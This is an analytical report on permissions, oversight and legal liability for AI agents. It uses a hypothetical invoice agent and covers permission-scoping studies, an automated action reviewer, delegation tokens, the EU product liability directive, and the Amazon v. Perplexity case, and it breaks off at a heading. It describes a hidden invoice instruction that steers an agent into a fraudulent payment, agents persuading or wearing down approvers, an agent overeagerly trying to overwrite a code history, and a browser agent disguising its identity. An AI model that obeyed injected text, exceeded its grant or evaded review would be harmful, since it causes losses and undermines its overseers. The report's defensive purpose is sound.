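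In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) instead have the agent submit a plan. The system finds the smallest set of permissions that covers every tool call in the plan, then asks the user for any that are missing. The researchers tested it on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When they had language models choose the permissions, commercial models reached only 70–83% of the optimum and open models 20–34%.

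In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests still needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, frequent confirmations could easily cause fatigue. The system also accepts whatever the user decides and doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted.

The smallest set for a plan may also not be the only reasonable one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. For example, the register might offer one scope for editing everything about supplier 417 and another for editing any supplier's bank account. Either would allow the correction, and neither contains the other, so somebody has to decide which is less dangerous.

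Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict how a user would answer a request for data access. They asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share in situations involving health, finance and entertainment. Their model combined each person's earlier decisions with those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those it was most confident about. Without a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%.

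Predicting people's answers might work for deciding whether an assistant may share a birthday with an airline. It is less suitable for bank accounts, partly because Wu and colleagues studied access to data, not actions. Their participants also often granted too much or too little access, and a model that predicts people's answers will learn their mistakes. If Dana has approved the last 30 changes without checking them, the best prediction is that Dana would approve the next one too.

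Writing the rules in advance doesn't necessarily prevent overreach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

A company comparing such systems should count the attacks each one stops and, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, also measure how often it refuses legitimate requests and how much work it gives the user. Anthropic's reviewer did well on refusals in an earlier test, blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff.

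### What the agent's reason is worth

The agent will probably explain its request: "Invoice 1191 shows a new account. The register is out of date, so the payment may fail." Dana should see this, because it points to facts that someone can check. But it is weak evidence that the supplier has changed banks. In terms of odds,

odds(genuine | reason) = odds(genuine) × P(reason | genuine) / P(reason | fraud).

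The agent would give the same explanation for a forged invoice as for a real one, so the two probabilities on the right are nearly equal and the explanation barely changes the odds. Calling the supplier on the phone number already in the register would change the odds much more.

The explanation can't authorize the edit, even if it is true. Under Zhou and Zhang's principle for evidence, it may inform a choice within the existing grant but can't expand the grant. Otherwise the agent could grant itself the right to make the edit. The invoice can't authorize the edit either. If a good enough reason conferred authority, anyone who could put text in front of the agent could give it new rights, and prompt injection would be a legitimate way to obtain them.

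Anthropic's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Including the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. But without them, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

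The reviewer could still mistake a user's remark for permission. In an early test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, Dana's message "sort out 1191" isn't consent to a new bank account.

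### Rules for approving requests

The approver should be someone who controls the right and may pass it on. Dana decides on a single edit within the ceiling. The administrator decides whether to raise the ceiling or add baseline rights, and should treat the agent's request as a suggestion to review the configuration rather than rush a decision because an invoice is waiting. After a refusal, the program should block the same request to any approver until the facts change, so that the agent can't wear someone down by repeating it.

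The approver should see the exact change. Ordinary software should fill in the details from the register and the invoice, because the model might leave something out. For invoice 1191, the screen could look like this:

```
Change one bank account
Supplier       417
In register    account ending 3007
Requested      account ending 8841
Source         invoice 1191, unconfirmed
Permission     one edit, within 15 minutes
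Alternative    hold the invoice and call the supplier
```

The agent's own explanation can go underneath, labelled as such. Zhou and Zhang also recommend showing less intrusive alternatives and grouping related operations into one request. Grouping is suitable for reading 20 orders from the same supplier, but not for 20 changes of bank account, since each could be a separate fraud.

Access should expire when the agent has made the edit, or after a few minutes if it hasn't. The program must then drop the editing scope, which the union in the step-up procedure would otherwise carry into the next token. If the agent needs the same right every day, the administrator should consider a narrow permanent rule, because approving the request daily without thinking about it provides no more control than a standing right.

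Some requests need a second person's approval, a practice known as separation of duties. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change, but that more consequential changes should be harder to make. Changes that redirect money, can't be undone or weaken a control are good candidates for a second approval. Requiring two approvals for everything would only double the number of prompts.

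Rule R4 already requires a second employee to confirm every change to a supplier's bank details. An agent that requests such a change is using Dana's authority, so Dana counts as the first employee and someone else has to confirm. The company can also forbid dangerous combinations of rights. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* includes such prohibitions in a proposed permission system, alongside a ceiling for each role. The company could bar any agent from both changing a supplier's account and preparing a payment to that supplier in the same task.

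A second approver helps only by catching what the first one missed. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them. Two clerks who look at the same forged invoice are likely to make the same mistake, so the second should confirm the bank account by calling the supplier on the number that was in the register before the invoice arrived.

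## Who answers for what the agent did

Two approvals make a wrong payment less likely but don't rule it out. Suppose the company bought the invoice agent from a vendor, and the agent uses another firm's language model. Hours after that firm replaces the model, Dana asks the agent to deal with invoice 1189, for €4,600. Two open orders match the invoice, which contains a hidden instruction to use the second, whose goods haven't arrived. The agent prepares the payment, and Dana's colleague releases it after seeing a matching order. The goods never arrive, and the supplier stops answering the phone.

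The company now has to establish which software acted (attribution), who in the organisation must explain and correct the mistake (accountability), and who must legally bear the loss (liability). The answers can differ. The agent prepared the payment, its sponsor may have to explain it, and the company may still bear the €4,600 loss.

### One payment in three logs

The payment system's log entry depends on how the agent logged in:

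```
Shared login      10:42  dana                    prepare 1189, €4,600
Device identity   10:42  invoice-agent           prepare 1189, €4,600
Delegation token  10:42  invoice-agent for dana  prepare 1189, €4,600, grant 77
```

With the first entry, Dana can't prove that the agent prepared the payment. If Dana did type it in and blames the agent, the company can't disprove the claim.

In March, a working group on AI identity told NIST in the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that sharing credentials between people and agents is the most pressing security threat to agent systems, and "functionally equivalent to giving another person your password". Its members report that private equity firms have AI assistants that log in as partners to examine merger documents, and that insurance companies have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.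 The submission names no firms and gives no figures, so it is evidence that the practice has reached sensitive work, but not of how common it is.

Sharing a credential also makes its theft harder to detect. Tools that look for stolen accounts rely on each credential belonging to one actor with fairly steady habits. If an agent processes 300 invoices at night under Dana's name, a thief doing the same is harder to notice.

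A device identity shows whether software prepared the payment, but not who asked for it. The request could have come from Dana, Milo or the nightly run. A token that names both Dana and the agent narrows this down, and the grant number can be used to look up what Dana had allowed. Even this doesn't prove that Dana made the request, because someone using Dana's unlocked computer would leave the same entry.

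| Question | Shared login | Device identity | Token naming both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did software prepare the payment? | unknown | yes | yes |
| Who asked for it? | unknown | unknown | probably Dana |
| What had that person allowed? | unknown | unknown | the terms of grant 77 |
| Why did the agent pick the second order? | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The OpenID Foundation group wants a fuller record of each grant, showing who issued it, which agent received it, which person the agent was acting for, what the grant covered and for how long, how far each step narrowed it, and the service's final decision. The group also distinguishes an agent's code from the running copy and from the instructions and other context that shape its behaviour. Two copies with the same name but different instructions may act differently, so the logged version should cover the instructions as well as the code.

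### Why the agent picked the second order

An access log records requests and decisions, but not the reasons for them. To investigate the reasons, the company would have to store everything the model read and wrote that morning. That record would include the hidden text, but it wouldn't prove that the text caused the choice, because the new model might have picked the second order anyway. Asking the agent wouldn't prove it either, because its answer is newly generated text that may not describe what determined the earlier choice.

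An experiment is more informative. The company can run the stored task many times with the hidden text and many times without it. Let p₁ be the share of runs with the text in which the agent picks the second order, and p₀ the share without it. If the stored task reproduces the original conditions, the probability that the text made the difference on Wednesday is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the agent picks the second order in 40 of 50 runs with the text and 3 of 50 without it, this gives (0.80 − 0.06) / 0.80, or 92.5%. These figures are invented, and 50 runs leave a margin of error. But a civil claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not, so a result like this could help in a dispute.

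The test needs the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time anyone investigates. It also needs the stored prompts, which contain suppliers' bank details, so the company has to restrict access to the prompts and decide when to delete them.

### Sponsors and custodians

A person must be accountable for what an agent does. The US General Services Administration (GSA) divides that accountability between two people in its *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), a guide for federal agencies that treats software workers as non-person entities. The sponsor is responsible for the software's compliance, answers questions from senior officials and oversees who has access to it. The custodian runs it day to day, including changing its credentials, tracking its inputs and outputs, and overseeing any retraining of its model. Both must reconfirm their responsibility every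 year, or every six months if the software could do critical harm.

The playbook measures potential harm with a points system. A private company could borrow it, and the invoice agent might score as follows:

| Factor | The invoice agent | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | runs unattended at night | 10 |
| Data | business records, no personal information | 5 |
| Networks | internal systems and the internet | 10 |
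| Effect of its output | affects outside firms, not critical | 25 |
| Accounts | standard, no administrator rights | 10 |
| Acting on its own conclusions | only after a person's review | 5 |
| Total | | 65 |

A total of 65 is in the "high" band (56 to 90). If the supplier register includes personal information, such as the home addresses of self-employed suppliers, the data factor rises from 5 to 55 and the total to 115, which is "critical". For critical software, the playbook suggests a sponsor at chief information officer level.

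An officer named as sponsor can stop the agent but has probably never looked at an invoice. Automatic sponsorship has the opposite weakness. Microsoft's Copilot Studio makes whoever builds an agent its sponsor, and that could be a junior clerk with no say over payment limits or the vendor's contract. In both cases the directory lists a sponsor, but when the wrong payment comes to light, the officer will repeat what others have explained, or the clerk will take the blame for decisions other people made.

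GSA partly guards against this by requiring the custodian to have access comparable to the software's. A custodian of the invoice agent could open both orders and see which goods had arrived. But that person could also prepare payments, so the company shouldn't let them release the agent's payments. The playbook likewise tells agencies to check that the software's role doesn't create such a conflict for human staff.

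Before naming a sponsor, the company should ask whether that person could read the logs, suspend the agent and get its instructions changed on the same day as a mistake. The OpenID Foundation group wants organisations to be able to revoke an agent's identity at once without affecting the human account, particularly if the agent's owner leaves, but they can't do this if the agent and the human share a password.

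The sponsor also shouldn't answer for everything. Dana should explain the instruction, the colleague should explain the release, and the administrator should explain why the payment system didn't check for delivery. The sponsor has to explain why the company used an agent whose model could change overnight without a test. In regulated work, accountability extends outside the company. The same group points out that when an agent carries out transactions for a private equity partner, the same rules apply as if the partner had acted directly, and that firms often overlook this.

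### Owners and operators of a thing

If a company's forklift damages a supplier's van, the supplier may have a claim against the company, the driver or the manufacturer, depending on what went wrong, but not against the forklift itself. Software is in much the same position under US agency law.

DeMott, the lead drafter of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, explains its position in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. Under the Restatement, a program can't be a legal agent because it isn't a person that can hold rights and owe obligations. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person's review, but the official commentary still calls it a tool.

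This can be stricter for the company than treating the software as an employee. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm an employee caused on a "frolic", a venture outside the job. DeMott says a program's malfunction isn't comparable to a frolic, even if nobody anticipated it. Dana's company therefore couldn't escape a claim merely by saying the agent went beyond its task.

DeMott wrote in 2006 about programs that operate within limits set in their code, but today's agents choose many of their own steps. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, still regard AI agents as fundamentally software and argue against managing them with legal incentives and penalties designed for people.

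However, a company isn't liable for every loss caused by a tool it uses. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show a lack of reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether that framework is adequate if careful use still can't remove the risk to other people. A victim could then suffer a loss even though no one was careless. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat surprising conduct by an AI system as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls. Some US senators want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on both makers and users of advanced models for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

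### Makers under the EU's new product rules

The maker's liability is clearest in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December.

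The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), make clear that cloud software counts too, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Several of the rules fit agents well:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.
- A defect that arrives with a later update still counts, if the update was within the manufacturer's control.
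- If an attacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either.

If a model is defective, both its provider and a vendor that builds it into an agent could be liable. A customer who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service can also become a manufacturer.

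None of this would recover the €4,600. The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Dana's company isn't a natural person, and money paid to the wrong party is pure economic loss, which doesn't trigger the directive by itself. A self-employed designer might be compensated if the same agent, used at home, destroyed the family's photographs.

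A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this. The same presumption applies if the product lacks legally required logging functions. In a complex case, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving a defect may need to show only that one was likely, without explaining how the AI system works.

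The presumption about missing logs may seldom help with invoice agents. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes finance agents as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness, which ordinary invoice matching does not do.

### Authority and loyalty in agency law

The delegate model suggests comparing the AI agent instead to a human agent who acts for someone else. Agency law recognises two main kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the delegator has communicated, that the delegator wants it to do so. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent is authorised and that belief is traceable to something the delegator did.

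Neither matches the permissions in a token. Actual authority can be narrower than those permissions. Dana's token allowed a payment of €4,600, but a human assistant told to "deal with 1189" couldn't reasonably believe that Dana wanted to pay for goods that hadn't arrived.

Apparent authority can be wider than actual authority. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a 1917 case that DeMott describes, a record company privately told its agent to hire singers on terms that made their pay depend on each concert's revenue. The agent instead promised unconditional pay, as was normal in the music business. The court held the company to that promise because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. Similarly, if Dana's company let an agent negotiate with suppliers, it might be bound by an ordinary-looking promise that exceeded a ceiling hidden in its rule table.

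But an outsider can't rely on just any sign of a connection. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man used an email address at Recovery Express's domain to buy scrap railcars, and a cheque for about $115,000 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because a company email address doesn't show what its holder may agree to. A mailbox for the invoice agent wouldn't show this by itself either. A job title, or a signed token that specifies the right to place orders, would be stronger evidence because it comes from the company and describes the authority.

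These are analogies, since a program isn't a legal agent. A court could reach the same result more directly by treating the agent's message as the company's own. Authority from a user also doesn't settle whether a website must accept the agent. That is the issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

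The analogy is weakest on loyalty. A human agent must put the delegator's interests first and avoid conflicts of interest. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent also sells suppliers an early-payment service, and the agent pays that service's customers first. A bookkeeper who did this for a commission would breach a duty to the company. The software owes no duty, so the company would have to bring a claim against the vendor, probably under their contract.

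Desai and Riedl find that computer science's theory of agents leaves out loyalty and conflicts of interest. They propose including these duties in the training that aligns models with human values. That training might make disloyal behaviour rarer, but it wouldn't give the company anyone to sue, so the company should still ban conflicts of interest in the contract.

### Rulings on what companies' AI tells the public

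The best-known case on whether a company can blame its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website indicated that a traveller could buy a ticket and then apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded applications made after travel.

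Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for all of it, and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to trust one page more than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

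The Regional Court of Munich ruled similarly on 9 June this year, holding Google liable for AI summaries in its search results that had falsely linked two publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, describing them as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

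Neither court had to decide that software can be a legal agent. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. That approach would probably lead to the same result in cases like these, but through different legal reasoning.

The rulings are limited precedents for Dana's company. *Moffatt* was a small claim in which the airline left out important evidence, including the contract terms it relied on. Both cases were about false statements to or about outsiders, not about an agent that moved money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies that chatbots invent. Two weeks earlier, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) had called its title question wide open.

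### Dana, the employer, the vendor and the model provider

After the payment for invoice 1189, everyone has someone else to blame:

| Party | Its argument | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | "I only asked the agent to deal with the invoice" | the wording of the request and the terms of the grant |
| Employer | "The vendor sold us an agent that obeys invoices" | the contract, and tests with and without the hidden text |
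| Vendor | "The customer didn't check deliveries, and the model changed" | the company's settings, the vendor's advice and its own tests |
| Model provider | "The vendor chose our model and should have protected it from outside text" | the provider's terms, its notice of the update and tests on both versions |

The company's first claim is against the supplier, who took money for goods that never arrived. If the supplier has disappeared, the company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from someone else.

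The money is unlikely to come from Dana. Many countries limit what an employer can recover from an employee for an ordinary mistake, and Dana's instruction was reasonable. The colleague who released the payment is in a similar position. Both may still have to explain what they did.

A claim against the vendor depends mainly on the contract: what the vendor promised about hidden instructions, what it told the customer to check, and any cap on damages. The EU directive forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract, but it doesn't cover this loss. A claim against the model provider is even harder to bring, because the provider's contract is probably with the vendor, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties without a contract. Nannini and colleagues note that the provider of an agent and the provider of its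 model can be different legal entities with different duties under the AI Act, but a regulatory duty doesn't automatically entitle Dana's company to compensation.

Changing the agent's entry in the company's directory from "device" to "delegate" would not change any of these claims. The supplier would still owe the goods or the money, and the terms of the vendor's contract would stay the same. But the way the agent logs in affects what the company can prove. With a shared login, the vendor can suggest that Dana prepared the payment by hand. With a device identity, it can suggest that a clerk told the agent to use the second order. A token that names both Dana and the agent, together with the stored prompt, would show that Dana typed "deal with 1189" and that the invoice contained the hidden text, so the vendor would have to defend its product.

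The same records could hurt the company. If Dana had typed "just use the second order", the stored prompt would support the vendor. The company couldn't safely withhold it, because a court may assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. The tribunal in *Moffatt* made that assumption when Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been.

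Such questions are cheaper to settle before anything goes wrong. The OpenID Foundation group wants every agent's identity linked to a person or corporation for liability purposes, and suggests learning from card networks, which already have rules on who bears a loss. Dana's company could similarly use its contract with the vendor to specify who pays if hidden text causes a wrong payment, how much notice the vendor must give before changing the model, and how long the old version must remain available for testing.

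## Whether an outside service must admit a user's agent

A contract with the vendor doesn't bind the other companies whose systems the agent uses. Suppose a supplier moves its invoices from email to a web portal, where customers can also place orders and change their delivery address. Dana has an account there and wants the invoice agent to log in and fetch invoice 1192.

Inside Dana's company, one organisation controlled every part of the agent's access. On the portal, two organisations do. The intersection rule becomes

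G = (M ∩ C) ∩ (D ∩ P).

Dana sets the task grant (M), and the company sets the agent's ceiling (C). The supplier sets what Dana's account may do on the portal (D) and the portal's rules (P), which may include a rule about software. Either side can shrink G, but neither can enlarge it alone. Dana's consent is therefore not enough to admit the agent unless the law takes away the supplier's right to refuse.

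### Entering as a bot or as a delegate

The supplier could register the agent as a known bot with its own account and a fixed right to download invoices. This is the device model, with the supplier as the administrator. The supplier would have to register an agent for every customer that wants this and record whose invoices each agent may see.

Alternatively, the agent could enter as Dana's delegate, with an OAuth token that names them both. The supplier then doesn't need to decide what the agent is for, because the agent gets part of Dana's access. This works only if the supplier has set up a service that issues such tokens.

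The agent can also simply use Dana's logged-in browser, which requires nothing from the supplier.

| How the agent enters | Whom the supplier can identify | Whom the supplier can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| As a registered bot | the software and its operator | the bot |
| With a delegation token | the software and Dana | the agent, without affecting Dana |
| Through Dana's browser | Dana | Dana, unless it can detect the agent |

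### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity released Comet in 2025, and it runs on the user's own computer. According to Judge Milan Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the Assistant shops for a customer by taking screenshots of the Amazon page, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser makes all the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

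Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to send a string that would reveal the Assistant and so let Amazon block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had refused repeated requests to identify Comet's agent openly. Amazon sued four days later, alleging that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

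Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

Perplexity described its agent differently in public and in court. In a company post quoted by CX Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". In court, it argued that the agent was "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's, much like a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the agent acts autonomously and that its actions are attributable to Perplexity, whose servers direct it. Calling the agent a tool helped Perplexity's case for admitting it, because a tool's actions are attributed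 to its user.

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". There was precedent for requiring the platform's authorization as well as the user's permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that third party.

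The injunction never took full effect, because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal. On 4 August, a three-judge panel set it aside. The judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool. They concluded that Perplexity had not used that tool to access Amazon's computers, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to access, and that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

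*Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter, because the court there assumed access without discussing it. The panel also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. On Amazon's reading, a customer who used Comet to shop might be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

### What the courts have and have not decided

The August ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these facts, and it expressly declined to create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

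| Question | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|
| Did Perplexity "access" Amazon's computers under the CFAA? | probably not, on this evidence |
| Would closer control over the Assistant change that? | undecided |
| Does a customer's permission override Amazon's refusal? | undecided, because the panel stopped at "access" |
| Can Perplexity be liable in tort for what the Assistant does? | undecided |
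| May Amazon restrict agents through its terms for customers? | the ruling leaves it free to do so |
| Must Amazon admit the Assistant? | no court has ordered this |

The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court refused, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

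Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The case was back in the district court, with no final judgment on any claim.

The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta. Customers who used it to shop got a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says the credentials go into secure storage and that Muse can't see them.

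The August ruling may not help Meta much. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's own cloud, so Meta's computers presumably contact Amazon directly, unlike Perplexity's. A court could still decide that the customer is the one using Muse, but it would need a different argument. Where the agent runs also matters for Dana. If the invoice agent runs on her company's own server, the company is visiting a portal where it is already a customer, but if it runs on the vendor's server, the supplier can argue that a stranger is logging in.

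### The argument for admitting delegates

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, published by Pattison and colleagues three weeks before the August ruling, makes a moral argument for admitting agents. If Dana may download an invoice, an agent that downloads it for Dana makes no new claim on the supplier, because Dana is exercising an existing right through it. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, since turning away the relative would block the patient's own authority. They argue that a service should therefore have a good reason to block a user's agent, as it should for refusing a particular browser.

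One objection is that services often refuse human delegates too, as when a gym refuses to admit a member's friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something the gym would otherwise sell, while an AI agent gains nothing for itself and was never a potential customer. That is true of the software, but the company behind it may gain. For example, Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity, and a shop has some reason to care who receives pictures of its customers' accounts.

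A deeper difficulty is that Dana's right to use the portal comes from the supplier, whereas a patient's authority over medical treatment doesn't depend on the hospital's terms. If the supplier's terms have always excluded software, Dana never had a right to send an agent. The argument is more convincing as a case for limiting which terms a service may impose. Pattison and colleagues do propose new laws, and they accept that current US law gives platforms wide freedom to block agents.

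Their proposal also requires an agent to stay within what the user authorised, so it may not collect training data for its developer. The agent must identify itself and show that it has a user's authority, but it needn't name the user on sites that people may visit anonymously. By this standard, Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself was reasonable, but a blanket refusal to admit it afterwards might not be. Unless services accept some limit on blocking, developers have little reason to identify their agents, because doing so makes them easier to block.

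### What the service has at stake

Pattison and colleagues would allow a service to restrict users' agents if the restriction serves a legitimate aim, no milder measure would achieve that aim, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Security is in principle a good reason to refuse an agent. The supplier can't inspect Dana's agent, and hidden text on a page could make the agent order the wrong goods. However, the service needs evidence of the risk. Amazon's expert described several dangers of Perplexity's Comet browser, but only one involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The Ninth Circuit panel found this evidence weak, partly because Perplexity said it had addressed the problems.

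Capacity is easier to measure. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one user query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If a share *a* of users' queries moves to such agents and nothing else changes, total traffic is multiplied by

(1 − a) + 20a = 1 + 19a.

If agents handle 5% of queries, traffic nearly doubles, which justifies a rate limit or a fee more readily than a ban. US courts have considered the actual burden in similar disputes. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a crawler that caused about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), another court held that mass emails were not a trespass because they didn't impair Intel's servers.

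Contract terms currently give a service its clearest legal way to keep agents out, although the contract is usually with the customer, not the agent's developer. The supplier may be able to close Dana's account if its terms ban agents. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a business that sells through its own app better than it fits a program running on a customer's computer.

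Lost advertising revenue is the most contested reason for refusing agents. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot. An agent may skip the sponsored products. Pattison and colleagues doubt that this justifies a ban, because the law lets people use ad blockers. But a right to block ads doesn't oblige a site to serve people who block them. A newspaper that depends on advertising has a better case for a ban than a shop that still earns money from selling its goods. A ban looks more suspicious when the service has its own agent, as Amazon does with Rufus.

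Pattison and colleagues concede that US competition law generally doesn't require companies to help their rivals. They think the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against services that secretly block agents, because doing so may deceive customers. In June, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an "AI AGENT Act" on access and fair treatment.

The law can require a service to admit a user's delegate. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, for example, banks must let licensed firms use a customer's online payment account if the customer consents. This is close to the dual model, because the firm needs both official registration and the customer's authority.

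### Signed requests: Web Bot Auth

A user-agent string is poor evidence, because any program can send any text. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a way for automated software to sign its requests instead. With the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
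2. When the agent requests a page, the program around the model adds the address of that directory, the times when the signature starts and expires, and the name of the key.
3. The program signs these details, together with the name of the site it is visiting.
4. The portal fetches the public key from the directory, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature and the times.
5. The portal looks up its own rule for this operator and decides whether to serve the page.

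In readable form, the signed details might be:

```
Site       supplier-portal
Operator   danas-company
Key        k7
Created    10:42:00
Expires    10:43:00
```

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's key signed a request for this site within that minute. A copied signature doesn't work on another site and soon expires. For stronger protection, the program can add a number that works only once and sign the page address and the content of the request.

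The signature doesn't prove that Dana sent the agent, that the agent understood Dana, or that the operator is honest. A fraudster can also publish a key and, if banned, return with a new website and key. A hardware-anchored registry would make returning harder, but the portal would still have to decide whom to trust.

Web Bot Auth therefore supplies the identification that Amazon wanted from Comet, in a form that others can't easily forge. It is closer to the device model than to the delegate model, because it identifies software and its operator. The portal needs a separate token to establish that the agent is acting for Dana. Web Bot Auth also lets the supplier block one operator without blocking every similar program.

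### Signed purchases: the Agent Payments Protocol

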